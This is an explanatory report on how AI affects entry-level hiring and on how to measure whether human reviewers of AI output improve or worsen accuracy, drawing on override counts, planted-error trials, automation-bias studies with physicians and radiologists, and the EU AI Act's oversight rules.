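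Anthropic kept growing, but the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. The number of junior technical staff may still have grown. Their share of existing technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent, but the whole company tripled in size over the past year. If the technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. Few other employers are growing fast enough for that to happen.

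Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern without the growth. In interviews, people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Because the interviewees all work for Anthropic's customers, the interviews can't show how common the pattern is.

#### The payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of American workers. They find no widespread job loss across the economy in data through June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the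 new version of the paper, reports that the updated data strengthen several of the patterns first found in August 2025.

The 19 percent measures how far employment in more exposed occupations fell behind employment in less exposed ones, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group grew from 100 to 110, employment in the more exposed group would have fallen from 100 to about 89. If the less exposed group grew to 123 instead, the more exposed group would be at about 100 and would not have shrunk.

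An earlier version of the study also grouped occupations by how people use AI in them, with labels from the Anthropic Economic Index. According to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2026), entry-level employment fell in occupations where AI use mostly automates work but not in those where it mostly augments it. One explanation the researchers offer is that young workers have mostly codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books, which AI replaces more easily than the tricks that come with experience.

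This is the best available link between usage labels and jobs, but it compares very different occupations. Wladawsky-Berger's examples of augmented work are management and repairs. Repairs involve physical work that a chatbot can't do, and both fields may have different hiring cycles from programming. The labels are also uncertain, because two schemes put collaboration on the same website at 53 and 82 percent. A better test would stay within one occupation and compare employers that adopted AI at different times.

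Critics have raised two other objections. One is that interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The other is that AI can't have caused any decline that started before employers were using it. Data through June 2026 help somewhat, because they show the gap widening steadily since August 2025, which fits spreading AI use better than a single shock in 2022. But a slower change, such as a growing surplus of computing graduates, could produce the same pattern.

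### What the logs leave out

Chat logs do not show what people do with the AI's output after the conversation ends. Shao and colleagues found that people appeared to use the output unchanged in 21 percent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13 percent of the highest-stakes ones, but they note that the real shares are probably lower because people may edit the text afterward. Logs also leave out the phone calls and meetings behind a request, and everything the person did without AI. In Anthropic's survey of its users, people thought AI could do more of their work than the logs for their occupations showed it doing.

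A log also doesn't record whether the user could have done the task without AI. Two people might upload the same contract and type "translate this document". One is bilingual and saves an hour of work. The other can't read the language and would otherwise have hired a translator or signed the contract without reading it. Both conversations get the label "directive". To address this, the March 2026 index uses Claude's judgment of whether a human could do each task without AI, but that is a guess about people in general, and the answer depends on the particular user.

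For the June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Those who delegated more were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and don't rule out lost skills. People who are enthusiastic about AI may also delegate more, which could explain some of their optimism.

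Each week, an employer could pick one session per employee at random and ask who would have done the task without the AI and what happened to the output. Suppose that for 100 delegated sessions, employees say they would have done 50 of the tasks themselves, a colleague or contractor would have done 20, and nobody would have done the other 30. Then the AI replaced human work in 70 sessions, and in 20 of those the person whose work it replaced doesn't appear in the log.

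## Testing whether the human in the loop changes the outcome

Many organizations that delegate work to an AI have a person check the results. For example, a doctor signs off on a computer's reading of a scan, or an editor approves a chatbot's draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

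Researchers measure what a reviewer adds by comparing the results when a person reviews the AI's work to the results when the AI runs alone. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on the results, and one who overrules the AI mostly when it is right makes them worse. The comparison is half of the test for synergy, the second of the four senses of complementarity.

### Counting what the reviewer fixes and spoils

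The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Save the AI's proposal before the reviewer sees it.
2. Record the reviewer's decision and how long it took.
3. Have other people, who have seen neither, work out the right answer for a random sample of cases.
4. Compare both the proposal and the decision with the right answer.

The sample has to include cases the reviewer approved. A company that investigates only overrides will learn how often they were justified, but not how many errors the reviewer missed.

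Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer overrides it 12 times:

| | Reviewer kept the answer | Reviewer changed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| AI wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If the reviewer corrected all five of the wrong answers they changed, the final accuracy is 83 + 5 = 88 percent, 2 points below the AI alone. A manager who saw only the 12 percent override rate would have thought the reviewer was actively overseeing the AI.

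Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × s.

Review changes accuracy by e × c − (1 − e) × s, where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its correct answers that she makes wrong. In this example, the change is 0.10 × 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.078 = −0.02, so review lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Review raises accuracy only if c/s is greater than (1 − e)/e, which is 9 here, and the reviewer's ratio is only 6.4. If a new model cuts the error rate to 2 percent, the required ratio rises to 49, so a reviewer who used to raise accuracy can start to lower it even if her c and s stay the same.

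Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated from radiologists' decisions in an experiment that they typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. If the reviewer's five corrections fixed missed findings and the seven answers she spoiled became false alarms, she prevented 5 units of harm and caused 3.5, so she is worth keeping on that scale.

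A hundred cases are also too few to judge her. She corrected 5 answers and spoiled 7, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 cases, so the shortfall of 2 could easily be due to chance. At the same rates over 2,000 cases, she would correct 100 answers and spoil 140, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The saved proposals show how the AI would have done alone, provided it would have produced the same ones without a reviewer. That may be false if the people who prepare the cases take less care because they know someone will check. An organization can test this by releasing a random share of low-risk cases without review.

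People working with an AI can perform much worse than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without one, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians.

### Planting errors

An AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time makes only about 50 errors in 2,500 cases, and often nobody knows which ones they are. Researchers can instead insert known errors into the AI's output and measure c directly by counting how many the reviewer catches. They also need unaltered cases to measure s, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every inserted error.

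In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged sound passages as errors.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the AI did not prompt her. A test that plants only false statements will miss omission errors. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions of information the paper should have contained. Clinicians may have similar trouble with AI-drafted notes, according to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, because they have to notice what is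 missing.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters found that 34 percent of a sample of planted contradictions did not flow from the surrounding sentences, which could give them away. The AI review systems tested in the paper also did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Planting too many errors can make reviewers unusually suspicious, and in live work someone has to remove every planted error before it can do harm.

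#### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

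Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent, and those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the three cases that contained them. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

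The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with bad advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 percent with correct suggestions to 20 percent with wrong ones, while the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

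#### Is following a wrong answer always a mistake?

If an AI is right 95 percent of the time and a doctor has no way to spot the other 5 percent, she should follow it every time, and she will then miss every error planted to test her. A low catch rate shows that review isn't working as a safeguard, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless or should trust the AI less.

A reviewer's value depends on both her catch rate and the AI's real error rate. Suppose she catches 40 percent of planted errors and makes 2 percent of right answers wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of real cases, she raises accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. If it is wrong in 5 percent, she raises it by 0.1 points. Using the error rate from the test with planted errors, which might be 30 or 50 percent, would greatly overstate her value.

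Artificial settings may also exaggerate how readily people defer to an AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias (excessive reliance on automated advice) in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. But expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias, since the mammography readers were specialists doing a familiar task.

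#### Where review works

*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians may be good at catching these errors because they remember what they said and did, which the software can't check.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found something similar in reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave. About a quarter of human reviewers' comments were about something missing, compared with 5 percent of AI reviewers'. When the researchers had three AI systems review the same changes, the best reproduced only 3.9 percent of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The test counted only those concerns, so an AI got no credit for finding a problem that people had missed. Still, the result suggests that an AI reviewer would be a poor substitute for these people.

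In both examples, as in the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, the person probably knew something the AI did not, such as what happened in the consultation or what the project needed.

### Why good advice did not help radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues studied an AI that was better than most of the radiologists it advised. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays, with or without the AI's estimated probability of each finding and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI saw only the X-rays. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, since no definitive test exists for most of these conditions.

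The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict.

The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent but hurt when it was uncertain, so the gains and losses canceled out in the average.

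#### Two errors in combining evidence

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how a radiologist combines her own view with the AI's:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds).

Odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. The AI factor is how much the AI's report should multiply the odds. An ideal decision-maker sets both weights, b and d, to 1 and counts only the information that the AI adds to her own. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own view. They also treated the AI's report as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

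Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist thinks this patient has a 20 percent chance of it. The AI reports 40 percent. Those odds are six times as high as an average patient's, so the report looks like strong evidence for the finding. But the AI is reacting to a faint shadow that she has already taken into account, and 40 percent is a fairly low score for an X-ray with such a shadow. Suppose the correct factor is therefore 0.8:

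| How she combines the evidence | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 17% |
| With the estimated weights, treating the AI as independent | 32% |
| With full weight on both, treating the AI as independent | 60% |

The radiologist should have lowered her estimate slightly, but she raised it. Because she gave the AI too little weight, her error was smaller than it would otherwise have been. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their estimates worse unless they also learn how much of its evidence they have already seen.

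The experiment is a limited test of review because the radiologists made their own diagnoses with the AI's help instead of approving or rejecting a finished one. The AI was also an academic image classifier first described in 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results extend to generative AI.

Moehring also worked on an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), he says this was mainly because the fact-checkers were overconfident in their own information, while the radiologists' main problem was neglecting the AI. Fact-checkers might therefore benefit from seeing their own error rates, and radiologists from seeing how the AI performs on cases like the one in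 front of them.

### Did the reviewer have a real chance?

A reviewer may catch few errors because her job makes catching them impossible. Accuracy alone won't reveal this, so an investigator should also check four other things:

- **Explanation.** Can she give the reasons for a decision without reading out the AI's? The investigator can ask about a random sample of approved cases, including a few with planted errors.
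- **Time.** If a careful check takes 12 minutes and she has 120 files in an eight-hour day, she can properly check only 40 of them.
- **Information.** Did her screen show the evidence she needed to notice the error? If not, even an ideal reviewer would have missed it.
- **Authority.** What happened the last few times she refused? If managers reversed nine of her last ten overrides, she has little power to change the outcome.

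Refusing the AI's output should also be as easy as approving it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. An investigator can compare the two choices by counting the steps each requires.

These measurements need repeating over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A test in the first month would have poorly predicted how the judges used the tool later.

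*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. An employer that records these details in its own workplace could therefore learn things it can't learn from the published experiments.

### Does a decision need a human owner?

Human review that doesn't improve accuracy might still be worth having if someone needs to answer for the decision. A patient who believes a diagnosis is wrong needs somebody who can explain it, reconsider it and put things right.

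*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) calls a judgment "unowned" when an AI has shaped it and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye's main example is peer review. A reviewer owns an AI's criticism if she checks it before adopting it, but not if she submits it without being able to explain it, even though her name is on the review. Ye proposes "ownership checkpoints" for the most important judgments, where a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections.

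Gonzalez and colleagues also treat accountability as an important part of designing human–AI teams. Anita Williams Woolley, a co-author, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* that people should provide "context, judgment, and accountability". Neither paper tests whether naming an owner leads to better decisions or faster corrections.

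The opposing argument is that a nominal reviewer makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Ye cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the nearest human even if that person had little control. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds to approve each AI diagnosis. If a diagnosis is wrong, the hospital can point to her signature, although the people who bought the system and set her workload had far more influence over the result. The approval step may also reassure managers enough that they never test the AI properly.

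The objection is a good argument against approval in name only, but it doesn't show that nobody should own the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, under which a system's behavior must lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. The doctor with 30 seconds per case fails that condition. A medical director who chose the system, sees its error rates and can switch it off may meet the condition without reviewing individual cases, though patients would still need someone who can explain and correct their diagnosis. The checks on explanation, time, information and authority can help determine whether a proposed owner qualifies.

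### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must reach its users in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
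- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

When a system identifies someone remotely from features such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 adds that organizations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

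These duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 covers much of what a reviewer needs, but it does not set a minimum catch rate or require proof that review improves decisions. The reviewer in the 100-case example might satisfy all five points and still lower accuracy. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since the physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically. To find out whether its oversight reduces risk, an organization will also have to run an override analysis or a planted-error test.

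### Ways to make review count

**Having people answer first** has some experimental support, mainly for keeping ideas varied. The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. In one part of the radiology experiment, participants judged each X-ray unaided before seeing the AI's prediction, but Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence across their designs that order affected diagnostic quality. In the data that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, clinicians also committed to a diagnosis first, and then rarely switched when the AI was right.

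**Reviewing only selected cases** looks promising, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated its benefits from their data and did not try it in a clinic. They worked out whether each case should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. For one type of finding, the best policy would reduce costly errors and save about $4.90 of the roughly $10 spent on a radiologist's time per patient. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely expensive, radiologists would handle only about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

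Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. Selective review also relies on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and in the experiments by Xu and colleagues it often wasn't. An organization that tries this approach should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the AI's confident answers.

Moehring proposes training the AI to complement the reviewer by focusing on information people are not already using. This would reduce the overlap that misled the radiologists. Such a tool might be less accurate on its own but more useful to a person.

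**Regular unassisted practice** also seems to be only a proposal so far. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend continuous training and evaluation but don't test a practice schedule. Practice might help because reviewers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skill to notice errors, as the disputed colonoscopy findings suggest.

An employer could test whether regular practice without AI helps reviewers catch the AI's errors by randomly assigning half of them to work without it one day a week. All reviewers would be tested on cases with planted errors at the start and again after six months. Suppose both groups catch the same share of errors at first and wrongly change equally few correct answers, but after six months the practice group catches 50 percent of the errors and the other group 40 percent. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, practice would produce 5 more corrections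 per 1,000 cases, which the employer could weigh against the output lost on practice days.
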